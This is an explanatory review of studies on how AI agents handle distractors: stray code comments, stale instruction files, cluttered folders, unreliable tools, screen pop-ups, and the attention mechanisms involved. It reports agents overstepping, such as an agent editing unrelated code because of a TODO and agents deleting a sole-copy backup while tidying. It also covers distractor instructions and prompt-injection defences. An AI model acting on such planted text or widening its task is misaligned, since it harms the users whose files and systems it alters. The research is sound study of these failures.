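Agents came across a comment about a bug in 13% of the sessions in which they read files. They ignored the comment in 94% of encounters and acted on it in 6%. Of those actions, 83% were unprompted, so roughly 5% of encounters led to a detour. The bug was already closed in 41% of the detours and still open in 57%. When it was open, the agent looked it up without editing code 61% of the time and edited code 39% of the time. In one case of editing, an agent investigating a different bug found a TODO and changed the code for downloading models. The developer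 objected, and the agent conceded that it had wrongly widened the job.

Sessions with an unprompted detour had 70% more steps, used 77% more tokens and kept the developer waiting 105% longer. These figures come from a regression that adjusted for the developer, code complexity, task type, model class, number of files read, length of the first request, and the step at which the comment appeared.

The agents ignored 94% of the comments, so it is odd that Saccone and Garikapati describe them as seeing "as a call to action" what people easily skim past. The total effect also looks modest. If each exposed session contained one encounter with such a comment, detours would occur in about 0.6% of the sessions in which agents read files, and the extra tokens would raise Google's total token use in these sessions by about 0.5%. The true figures are higher if sessions often contain several encounters.

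This 6% is compatible with TAB's 59% because the tests used different kinds of distractors. A TODO comment is usually a programmer's reminder to other programmers, and is rarely presented as help with the agent's current task. Mavali and colleagues wrote their distractors to look relevant and put them next to information the agent had to find.

### Do the comments cause the extra cost?

Google's data show how often agents follow up old comments when working for real developers, which no laboratory test can do. But the data can't show that the comments caused all the extra cost. An agent may be more likely to look up a stray bug when the request is vague or the problem is hard, and such sessions would be long anyway. Long sessions also give the agent more chances to go back to a comment. The regression adjusts for some of this, but the length of a request is only a rough measure of how vague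 it is.

The measure of detours may miss agents that do the work described in a comment without using the bug number. It also counts some lookups that may have been sensible, since an old bug report can explain why the code looks the way it does.

Google has since been in a position to run a better test. Over six months, its agents removed thousands of obsolete TODO comments, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the deletions. If the company had cleaned a random half of the files first, it could have compared the cost of similar tasks in the two halves. Saccone and Garikapati don't report such a comparison.

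*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem. Many software projects have a file of instructions for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The researchers found three real lines in such files that were outdated because part of the code had moved. Over 732 runs, they had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix small bugs with the line left as it was, corrected or deleted, and kept everything else the same.

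The agents used the outdated location in 78 of 80 runs when it was part of the command for running tests, which every fix required. They used it in 55 of 80 runs when it was part of a procedure, and in none of 84 runs when no task needed it. As in TAB, the text influenced the agents most when it seemed relevant to the job. The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions. The extra work was clearest for Sonnet, which needed 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. When the line was deleted, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests and again needed 7.8 calls.

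The agents in this experiment didn't take on extra work, and none edited an instruction file in any run. In 22 of its 120 runs on the project with the outdated procedure, Haiku told the user about other outdated parts of the file, and often added that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug.

A second controlled study, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), also found a small average effect. It gave Claude Code matching clean and messy versions of the same projects. Over 660 runs, the pass rate didn't change, but the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens on the clean code. That is far less than Google's 77%, but it is an average over all runs, while Google's figure covers only the few sessions in which an agent had already taken a detour.

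### Would the user have wanted it?

One objection is that people leave notes in shared projects for the next person to follow. If someone has left a note to run the tests before saving, a good colleague runs them. Users also leave details out of their requests and rely on the agent to fill them in. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, says that in agentic work the model should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

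Following too few instructions is also a fault. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined agents' code changes in 268 public projects and found that the agents complied with 59.8% of the instructions in the projects' files for agents. Agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never. By contrast, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally followed such files. Following them led to more testing and higher costs, but no significant change in how many tasks the agents solved.

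TAB's design answers part of the objection, because an agent has to use text that its user didn't write. An agent that ignored everything in the environment would have a $U$ close to zero, and the prompt-injection defences that the researchers tried often failed in this way. Opus's stated reason for skipping the kernel instruction also can't be the whole rule it followed, because it used the cue, which didn't come from the user either.

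The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, had a better rule. By default, the model must treat instructions in files and tool results "as information rather than instructions". Under this rule, an agent can use the fact that there are 11 records, because it helps with the user's request. It can also note that somebody wants the kernel version saved, without saving it.

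However, TAB doesn't establish that users would mind the extra work. The closest distractors include a false reason to think they help with the task, and an agent may have no easy way to check it. Reviewers judged whether the least relevant version was completely unrelated to the task, but for the closest version they were asked only whether it showed awareness of the tools involved. Both versions call for the same action, so the reviewers' judgment of the least relevant one still shows that the action is unnecessary. But an agent that believes the false reason is making a more understandable mistake than one that obeys any instruction it sees.

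The objection is also stronger for some distractors than for others. Few people would mind an extra list of software packages. Other TAB distractors involve registering login keys or scheduling recurring jobs, and a stray comment is hardly a good reason for an agent to do either. TAB gives all of these the same weight. The researchers could ask people who run such projects which actions they would have approved in advance, to find out how many were unwanted.

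Even when no stray instruction is present, how clearly the user sets limits affects how often agents overstep them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests such as tidying a folder, where an agent may also delete a backup holding the only copy of some passwords. On 76 scenarios, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, and in 15.8% when the researchers removed that statement. With another model, GLM-4.6, the rate rose from 0% to 17.1%, though the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a broader set of scenarios that also varied in other ways.

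The harness made an even larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues ran in a mode that asks before continuing. TAB used one harness for every model, so a model's resistance could be quite different in another product.

Dana's assistant can move the meeting, leave Spring Drafts where it is, and mention the line in its reply, so it doesn't have to guess whether Dana wants the folder archived. TAB would count this as resisting the distractor, and Dana could still have the folder archived by answering "yes".

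## What happens when the clutter is in files, tool lists or the screen?

Agents do worse when testers clutter their files or screens, but how much worse depends heavily on the agent. In August 2026, extra files lowered one model's score by 2% to 25%, depending on the harness it ran in. In September, pop-ups, delays and other screen noise lowered the success rates of seven agents by 14% to 79%. There is no comparable figure for tool lists, because every version of the largest test includes unreliable tools.

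In one morning, Dana's assistant might find the client's contact sheet beside two older copies, have to choose between two calendar tools with similar descriptions, and lose sight of the calendar when an update dialog opens. Comparing dates would help it pick the right copy, and reading the descriptions would help it pick the right tool, but it would have to close the dialog before it could carry on.

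### Old copies and duplicates

In *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 200 tasks from user sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform. They restored each workspace to its state just before the user made the request, including old work, temporary notes and similarly named files. Reviewers kept a task only if an agent could complete it with what was in the restored workspace.

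For their noise experiment, the researchers used a program to add backups, old versions, duplicated text, and files with conflicting values or corrupted content. At the highest of three levels, the program made distractors for every file in the workspace, up to ten files per task. Five harnesses ran the tasks with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. These are their scores out of 100:

| Harness | No added files | Most added files | Relative fall |
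|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 2% |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 | 13% |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 | 16% |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 | 23% |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 25% |

A checklist of explicit requirements makes up 30% of these scores and a language model's rating of the finished work makes up the rest, so they are not pass rates. A fall of 20 points could mean that all the work got somewhat worse or that some tasks failed completely.

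DuMate's small loss is less impressive because the tasks come from its own users, some workspaces contain files it produced in earlier sessions, and some of the benchmark's authors also co-wrote the paper they cite for DuMate. These ties don't affect the gap between OpenCode and Hermes. Both ran the same model, so the gap suggests that the harness affects how well an agent copes with messy folders.

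The cause of the failures in the cluttered workspaces is less clear, because Niu and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause only for the version without added files. The limit of 30 minutes per task is probably not the main explanation. Some agents may have run out of time while looking through duplicates, but DuMate lost the least when files were added, even though it was already the slowest of the five with this model, at about 17 minutes per task without them.

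Some of the added files may also have made tasks ambiguous. Suppose the program puts a second budget with a different total into Dana's folder, and Dana asks for a summary of "the budget". If nothing shows which copy is current, a careful assistant can only ask. The researchers say the distractors leave the necessary inputs unaltered, but an agent may still be unable to tell those inputs from a conflicting copy. They describe human checks of the original tasks but not of the added files.

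### Tools that come with a warning

Agents with access to thousands of tools usually can't fit every tool's description in the context, so the harness lets them search for tools as they work. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools. Each search returns at most 30 tools, and every task takes at least five different tool calls to solve.

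The library includes unreliable variants of working tools. They seem to do a similar job, but according to their descriptions, they are unavailable or may return irrelevant, outdated or wrong results. In Dana's case, the library might include both `update_event` and a second tool described as often changing an old copy of the calendar. An agent that reads both descriptions has no good reason to call the second tool.

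Liu and colleagues measured how often agents relied on such tools anyway. The last column of this table gives the share of attempted tool calls that the test environment rejected because the agent had used a value from an unreliable tool:

| Model (June 2026) | Tasks solved | Calls that reused a bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 0.0% |
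| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The last column doesn't show how often agents called the unreliable tools, because it leaves out calls whose results the agent discarded. Still, agents that reused bad values more often didn't consistently fail more tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash never reused a bad value but failed almost half the tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reused bad values more often than GPT-5.4 and solved more tasks. Trusting tools that carry a warning is probably not the main reason these agents failed.

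More often, the agents chose badly among tools they had already found. In failed runs, they had already found a useful tool before 78% of the calls that brought them no closer to the answer. About three quarters of these calls used a tool from the agent's recent searches. The agents had often found the useful tool earlier, so they seem to have favoured whatever they found last.

In a harder version, the researchers replaced some of the tools a solution needs, but always left at least one other route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Most of this drop comes from losing useful tools and from having more chances to make a mistake on a longer route, rather than from distraction.

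The tests with replacement tools are more informative, because the researchers removed the same working tools each time and varied how the replacements behaved. Some returned an error message. Others did a related job, such as looking up the status of an order instead of a refund. A third type returned a wrong value without any warning, such as a refund status of "tuna". These silent failures did the most harm to all four models in this comparison, more than the lookalike tools did. In the retail tests by Wang and colleagues, error messages did the most harm. That may be because an error message is more useful when the agent has another route, as it always did in the replacement-tool tests, than when the broken tool is the only source.

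*PlanBench-XL* includes the unreliable variants in the library in every version of the test, so it can't measure how much they lower success. Running the same tasks without them would measure this.

### Interruptions on the screen

OSWorld-Noisy, the disturbed desktop in the *ENVS* paper, has 153 noise generators, small programs that cause interruptions. Of these, 45 imitate a second user, 99 produce notifications, dialogs and the like, and 9 interfere with the agent's own window. Three rules are meant to keep every task solvable:

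1. The noise never types or clicks in a window that it did not open itself.
2. It never touches a file or folder that the grader uses.
3. The agent can recover with a few ordinary actions, such as closing a dialog or clicking back into its window.

Under these rules, a pop-up might intercept the assistant's typing as it enters "14 May", but it can't change the calendar entry. The rules don't guarantee enough steps to recover, however. Agents had 15 steps per task, and the designers time each interruption to leave some for recovery, but a task that takes 14 steps without interruptions leaves only one to spare, whenever the pop-up appears.

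In the evaluation, each of 300 tasks had one interruption, at the same point for every model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, solved 22.7% of the tasks without interruptions and 20.3% with them, a difference of seven tasks. The scoring could hide a larger effect, because a task counted as solved if any of eight runs succeeded. For example, if interruptions cut an agent's chance of success per run from 50% to 30%, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs would fall only from 99.6% to 94.2%.

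The model was also too weak for most of the tasks, and an interruption can't measurably hurt performance on a task that the agent would have failed anyway. On 214 of the tasks, the model solved five without interruptions and four with interruptions. Nearly all of the loss came from the other 86, which the researchers had chosen because the model sometimes solved them.

*RealGUINoise* uses stronger models and a wider range of noise. It tests agents on 207 tasks in copies of real websites and Android apps, altered in 42 ways. Agents had three tries of up to ten steps each and passed a task if any try succeeded. In a pilot study, people completed all the noisy tasks they were given within ten steps. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other six agents on GPT-5.5.

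Four of the seven agents show how results varied with design. Two choose a point on the screen to click, and two choose from a list of buttons, links and fields that software extracts from the page or app:

| Agent | Works on | How it chooses a target | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | Point on screen | 85.6% | 71.4% |
| WebVoyager | Web | Listed element | 31.3% | 17.9% |
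| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | Point on screen | 40.0% | 25.7% |
| AppAgent | Phone | Listed element | 40.0% | 8.6% |

On the web, the agents that choose from a list lost 43% of their clean scores, compared with 17% for those that choose a point on the screen. On phones, the losses were 79% and 36%. When noise changed only the appearance of the screen, several list-based agents again lost more than those that choose a point. One possible reason is that a list can still include a button that a pop-up has covered, while a screenshot shows that it is covered.

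The evidence for this pattern is thin, and the researchers call it exploratory. The agents differ in many other ways, and in percentage points WebVoyager lost slightly less than Self-Operating Computer. There were only 35 phone tasks, and under noise one phone agent solved nine of them and the other solved three. OpenManus had the smallest relative fall of the seven agents, at 13.8%. In this set-up it received only text from its tools, without screenshots, so some of the visual noise may never have reached it.

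Noise that affected timing, such as slow loading or an incoming call, lowered success by 35% on average, while visual noise lowered it by 16%. Some types, including incoming calls, lowered it by 100%. But with 207 tasks across 42 types, each type has only about five tasks, so a phone agent that solves 40% of them without noise would show a 100% drop if noise made it fail two. The categories also mix distractions, such as a fake search bar that an agent may use instead of the real one, with other problems, such as a slow page that delays information the agent needs.

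In noisy runs, agents also took more actions that the testers had marked as unsafe. Claude Computer Use avoided such actions in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of noisy ones, and AppAgent's figure fell from 100% to 54.3%. Some of this increase may be because a page with deceptive buttons gives an agent more unsafe things to click.

Even when an agent succeeded both with and without noise, it usually took quite different steps in the two runs. On average, turning one run's steps into the other's took edits equal to 81% of the clean run's length. Noise didn't cause all of this difference, since two clean runs of the same task would also differ.

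### ShellBench, a test with clutter built in

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built clutter into the tasks in *ShellBench* from the start. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants by topic, and developers built 100 everyday tasks around common ones. The typical workspace has 188 files, including emails, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. According to *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), most tasks contain a complication such as outdated records, similar-looking accounts, conflicting information or malicious instructions.

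Twelve models ran the tasks in up to five harnesses in November 2026, for a total of 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). GPT-6 Luna had the lowest, at 18.8%. For most tasks, a run passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are typically seven or eight.

Messy files alone do not explain why the best agents fail almost four times in ten, as one of the published tasks shows. The user wants a restaurant for four people that evening, and the workspace has 180 files. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email from the same day, it is closed for a private event. Another restaurant has two branches, and the free table is at the wrong one. These are good lookalike distractors, and agents passed only 28.6% of the runs.

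Yet 522 of the 531 runs chose the right restaurant, so the distractors rarely misled agents about where to eat. In 331 runs, the only failure was that the answer didn't name all the files behind the decision about budget and timing, though the user had asked for them.

Koc and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the criteria about naming sources, without those about outdated information, and without either:

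| Model | All criteria | Without sources | Without outdated information | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 64.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 31.9 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

GPT-6 Astra's score rises by 8.3 points when the criteria about outdated information are removed, but about half of that gain or more concerns what the agent cited, so it is not simply the effect of old files. The score rises by 8.0 points without the source criteria and by 12.2 without either group, which is 4.1 less than the sum of the separate gains. At least 4.1 points must therefore come from runs that pass whichever group is removed. Those runs can have failed only on criteria that belong to both groups, such as naming the record that settles a conflict.

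The rest isn't a clean measure of distraction either. One criterion requires the agent to identify an old train journey as superseded, so an agent that sensibly ignored the journey without mentioning it would fail. Old files may also cause mistakes that other criteria catch. In a task about freight charges, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could have been caused by confusing records or by bad arithmetic. When the model Muse Wonder Full ran in the Claude Code harness, 19% of runs left no files, which may have nothing to do with clutter.

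A clean version of each task would help to separate these causes. Without one, we cannot know how many of the failed runs would have succeeded without the clutter.

### Built-in and injected clutter

Deleting files to make a clean version of a *ShellBench* task can also change what the answer must include. In the restaurant task, the answer has to explain briefly why the other places won't do. If a tester removes the closed restaurant, the agent has less to explain, so the task becomes easier even for an agent that distractors never affect. To compare the versions fairly, the tester would have to score both only on criteria that apply to both, such as whether the agent chose the right restaurant.

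The old listing, the email about the private event and the user's plans all belong to one story, which makes built-in clutter realistic but also causes this difficulty. The shared story lets an agent work out which record to trust and why. A generated copy with a changed number often has no such history. It may be unfairly hard to reject, or too easy if all the copies have similar names.

Built-in clutter can still be artificial. Developers created the files in *ShellBench* for the test, and reviewers considered each task's difficulty before accepting it. The leftovers in *DuMateBench* are closer to ordinary mess because real users and earlier agent runs produced them. However, every version of the test includes those leftovers, so the results show only the effect of adding the generated files.

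When testers inject the clutter themselves, they can tell much more easily what caused a fall in performance, because they can run the same task with and without it, or increase the amount in steps, as Niu and colleagues did. But the result applies to the amount and type of clutter they chose. One pop-up per task, or distractors for every file in a folder, may be very different from the clutter on a particular user's computer.

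A tester could make a better comparison with the *DuMateBench* workspaces by removing the real leftovers that a task doesn't need and running the agents on both the tidied and the original workspace. The difference in scores would show how much ordinary clutter hurts performance, which can't be learned from the generated files or *ShellBench*. Someone would have to check every deletion by hand, because a file that looks like rubbish may be the only one that explains why another is out of date.

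## Why does irrelevant text change what a model does?

Irrelevant text can change a model's answer because the model draws on its whole context every time it writes a word. In small models, researchers have traced part of this effect to a few components and undone some of it by blocking those components' access to the added text. The evidence from reasoning models and agents is weaker. Wrong answers tend to come with more attention to the distractor and longer reasoning, but either could be a result of the mistake rather than its cause.

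### How added text gets into an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. The layers contain attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the place where the model is about to write. A head gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' information in those proportions. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, its weight is

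$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose Dana's assistant is about to write the new date of the meeting. To keep the numbers small, we can treat each email as a single token. One attention head gives the latest Marlow Foods email a score of 3 and ten other emails a score of 0, so the needed email has a weight of $e^3/(e^3+10)$, or 67%. With a hundred other emails, each also scoring 0, its weight falls to 17%, and most of the mix comes from messages about desks and van hire.

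A real model has many heads (Llama 3 8B has 1,024), and most of them may give the office move almost no weight. Later layers can make up for a poor mix in an earlier one. The arithmetic therefore shows only how irrelevant text could do harm, and researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it does.

### Computers and the capital of Germany

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked inside five small base models (not assistants): Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. They gave the models short prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and put other text, usually about 12 or 100 tokens long, in front of each prompt.

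They sort such text into five classes. The table shows how an example of each changed the model's raw score for "Berlin" as the next word:

| Class | Text before the question | Change in Berlin's score |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
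| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered Berlin's score almost as much as a false statement about Munich did. The sentence about France is a lookalike, but it raised the score, probably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

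Irrelevant text also changes the scores of other words, so a fall of 2.3 in the score of "Berlin" does not necessarily cut its odds to a tenth, as it would if the other scores stayed the same. Averaged over all the factual questions, short irrelevant text lowered the right answer's score in Llama by 1.45, but reduced its lead over the highest-scoring alternative by only 0.28. In Qwen, short irrelevant text raised both the score and the lead. The longer irrelevant texts did more consistent harm, reducing the lead in all five models by 0.7 to 1.3.

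#### Which heads are involved?

Some attention heads in the middle layers draw on text that contains an answer. These heads gave about 1% of their attention to unrelated filler, but 19–27% to the right answer when the added text stated it. They also attended strongly to wrong answers of the right type, such as another city. This could help explain why lookalikes often do more harm than filler, but it doesn't explain why filler does any harm.

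The researchers then scored every head on a combination of how much attention it gave the irrelevant text and how much less it directly supported the right answer when that text was there. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. Short irrelevant text drew 9 to 25 percentage points of these heads' attention. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of this attention would otherwise have gone to the marker at the start of the prompt rather than to the question.

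With the added text, these attention heads gave more support to words like "Computers" and less to the right answer, "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads passed on less information from the rest of the prompt, including the question. The irrelevant words did almost nothing to lower it directly.

Kukreja and colleagues also compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same number of tokens. Measured against this filler, much of the drop in support for the right answer disappeared, but the extra support for the distractor's words remained. Some of the damage that looks like distraction therefore probably comes from adding any text at all.

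#### Undoing the damage

To test whether these changes matter, the researchers intervened in the models as they answered four harder sets of questions, including GSM-IC. They first ran each question without the distractors and copied the model's internal state at the last token into the run with distractors. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. The result is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems, because the researchers copied the state with only two layers left to run. By then the model's next word is almost determined, so copying the state is nearly the same as copying the answer.

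Blocking particular heads is a better test. When the researchers stopped about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context at the last token, the models recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. In HotpotQA, eight irrelevant passages lowered Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and blocking the heads raised it to 47%. In each model, at least nine of the ten highest-scoring heads for factual questions were also among the top ten for every other task.

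This is good evidence that reading through these heads causes part of the harm, though the 57% is uncertain. The appendix gives a recovery of 45.3% for medical questions, but the main table gives 63.3%. Using the lower figure would reduce the average to about 52%. The researchers don't report how blocking ten random heads affects results on these four tasks. On the simple factual questions, blocking a similar set of twenty heads reliably helped in only three of the five models.

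### More lookalikes, more chances to be wrong

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that the number of lookalikes should matter. The needed fact's attention score has a limit, while the lookalikes' scores vary, and the highest of a thousand scores is likely to be higher than the highest of ten.

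Suppose the needed email again has a score of 3, and the lookalikes' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One lookalike has a 0.135% chance of scoring above 3. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ lookalikes does so is

$$P(\text{outscored}) = 1 - 0.99865^N$$

The chance is 1.3% for ten lookalikes, 12.6% for a hundred and 74.1% for a thousand. To keep it at about 12.6% with a thousand lookalikes, the needed email would have to score about 3.64 instead of 3. The score it needs grows very slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$, so a model that gets slightly better at recognising the right email could cope with many more lookalikes.

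Ghaffari and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on accuracy. If the model answers reliably only when the needed fact has at least half of the attention, the limit is

$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$$

where $a_0$ is the highest accuracy the model can have when the fact gets less than half, $\gamma$ is the fact's highest possible score, $\sigma$ is the spread of the lookalikes' scores, and $\Phi$ gives the chance that a standard normal value falls below a given number. In the example, $\gamma/\sigma$ is 3.

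Actual accuracy could be far below this limit, because many weak distractors can lower it as much as one strong distractor. In the earlier example, a hundred ordinary emails cut the needed email's attention weight to 17%, although none of them outscored it. A model that needed half of its attention on that email would have failed.

#### Same length, different distractors

In their main experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues kept the length fixed and changed the kind of distractor. Each context had 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and only one answered the question. For "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", the model had to find the record that says Dragonstone and give its ID. These are the shares of correct answers from two of the three models:

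| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| Other kinds of facts from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
| The same sentence about other characters' castles | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| The same sentence about characters who share the surname | 100% | 98.3% |

The third model, Gemma 3 12B, rejected 96% of the requests because of their length, so its results mean little. Only Claude's drop to 88.9% is statistically significant, and it comes from four wrong answers out of 36. About a third of Claude's calls failed and do not count toward its scores. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even when it answered wrongly, so it had apparently found the evidence and then misused it.

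The surname result doesn't fit the theory well. Records that share both the sentence and the surname with the needed record should compete with it most strongly, yet they did less harm than records with unrelated names. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that first names were still enough to tell the characters apart. They didn't measure attention in this experiment, so they can't check whether any record received more attention than the needed one.

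Attention scores were measured in two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B, with up to 100 distractor sentences. The scores were not normally distributed, and with 100 sentences they were not independent. Still, Llama's highest distractor score grew much as the theory predicts. Gemma answered all 30 of its questions correctly, so its results can't show whether attention scores explain errors.

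Another of their experiments provides little evidence about attention, because the model had no way to tell which answer was right. Among fifty distractors, one close copy of the evidence lowered Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 67%, two lowered it to 33%, and five to 7%. The copies had the same wording as the evidence and differed only in the secret code they contained. Guessing among the codes would give 50%, 33% and 17%.

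The number of documents had a smaller effect when the questions were answerable. GPT-4.1's accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at about 65% as the context grew from 29 to 232 documents, then fell to 57% with 3,711 documents. This slow decline is compatible with the theory, but the context had also grown to about 512,000 tokens, and its length could also explain the decline.

### Does longer reasoning cause the errors?

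Lee and colleagues found the same link between attention and mistakes in a reasoning model. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added. One problem begins with a cat and a dog, then adds a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. The model gave much more attention to the added text when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

The extra attention may have caused the errors, or it may have resulted from them, since a model that has already started calculating with the cat's weight has to keep attending to it. Blocking attention to the added text and rerunning the problem, as in the experiments with intrusion heads, would distinguish these explanations.

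In NoisyBench, models also wrote longer reasoning and made more mistakes when the distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so the models weren't just writing more because they had more to read. But this comparison pools random documents, random chats and lookalikes, so the most similar distractors probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

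Long reasoning could be linked to errors because a model may both think longer about hard questions and fail them more often. Lee and colleagues largely rule this out. They generated five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the five ranks. Each rank contains one answer to every question, so the questions are equally hard in all five.

Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but more accurate on Musique and the retail part of TauBench. With lookalike distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four. The questions were the same in both conditions, so the lookalikes must have changed how length and accuracy are related.

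That still doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Five attempts at one question can go differently by chance. If Dana's assistant opens the Marlow Floors thread first, it may spend several paragraphs trying to reconcile two dates and then choose the wrong one. Opening that thread first would explain both the length and the error, and cutting the reasoning short might only make the assistant choose the wrong date sooner.

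In a controlled test, the testers, not the model, have to set the amount of reasoning. Wang and colleagues came close by comparing eight models with reasoning on and off. With tool noise on τ²-bench, six scored higher with reasoning on and two scored the same. Qwen3-Max, for example, went from 34% to 56%. Reasoning therefore didn't make these models worse under noise overall, although a moderate amount could help while a very long chain does harm. Testers could check this by randomly assigning several reasoning budgets to the same questions with distractors.

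Wang and colleagues read some of the failed runs and report that the models, while reasoning, mistook the noise for an important clue and built a logical-looking argument around it. This is a plausible account of those runs, but the comparison between runs with reasoning on and off suggests that reasoning prevents more errors than it adds.

### Uncertainty during an agent's run

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's choice of next token. It is close to zero when the model gives one token nearly all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Lee and colleagues found that entropy rose steadily as they added lookalikes, from zero to ten per question.

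Wang and colleagues tracked entropy from start to finish in 50 agent runs from six scenarios. In clean runs, entropy fell as the agent worked. Noise in the user's messages made it high at the first step, when the agent had to work out what the user wanted. Noise in tool results kept it relatively high from the middle of the run to the end.

The testers added the noise themselves, so it is reasonable to think that it caused the difference between the curves. It is less clear that the uncertainty caused failures, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis shows only correlations. An agent should be less certain after the calendar returns an error. The late part of a curve may also come mainly from long runs, which are more likely to be going badly.

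The curves also fit poorly with the researchers' suggestion that agents in the middle of a run mistake noise for reliable evidence. That mistake should make an agent more confident, but tool noise made the agents less certain from the middle onwards. Some agents may have been confidently wrong while others were confused, and an average curve can't separate the two.

### From one answer to a long run

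Attention works the same way at every step of an agent's run, so irrelevant text can affect each decision in the way Kukreja and colleagues traced. The size of the effect in agents is much harder to infer from their tests, where the damage to the right answer's score stopped growing at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text and the longest texts had 300. If the damage levelled off in the same way for whole inboxes, forty messages about desks would do little more harm than one paragraph. Agents' scores often keep falling over tens of thousands of tokens, so other causes probably matter too, such as lookalikes, extra work and the agent's own earlier mistakes.

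Training also changes which heads matter. Llama-3.1-8B and the version trained to follow instructions shared only six of the ten heads the researchers would block in each. Developers train current agents much further, to call tools and work through long tasks. The capital-city prompts also can't explain why an agent archives a folder because of a line in someone's notes, since "Computers are useful" isn't an instruction.

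The biggest difference from the one-word tests may be that an agent writes part of its own context. In those tests, the distractor stays in one place, and researchers can block it. But if Dana's assistant reads the Marlow Floors email and writes "client wants Wednesday" in its plan, blocking the email five steps later would leave the wrong date in the plan. Serval's experiment with altered counts showed how readily a small model continues from a wrong value in its own history. Unlike a model giving a one-word answer, an agent can also recover by reopening the client's email before it changes the calendar.

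## How should pass rates under noise be calculated and compared?

Reasonable ways of summarising the same runs often give different answers about how much harm the noise did and which agent coped best. On NoisyBench, for example, one model's fall is 81% with one kind of average and 45% with another. The safest approach is to report the clean and noisy pass rates themselves, from several runs of the same tasks, with an uncertainty range for the difference.

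### Points and percentages

If an agent's clean pass rate is $C$ and its noisy pass rate is $N$, the absolute fall is $C-N$, in percentage points. The relative fall is $(C-N)/C$, the share of its clean score that the agent loses. In the February 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, noise in tool results lowered DeepSeek-V3-0324's score on τ²-bench from 47% to 31% and GPT-5.2's from 81% to 61%:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | GPT-5.2 | Which looks more robust? |
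|---|---|---|---|
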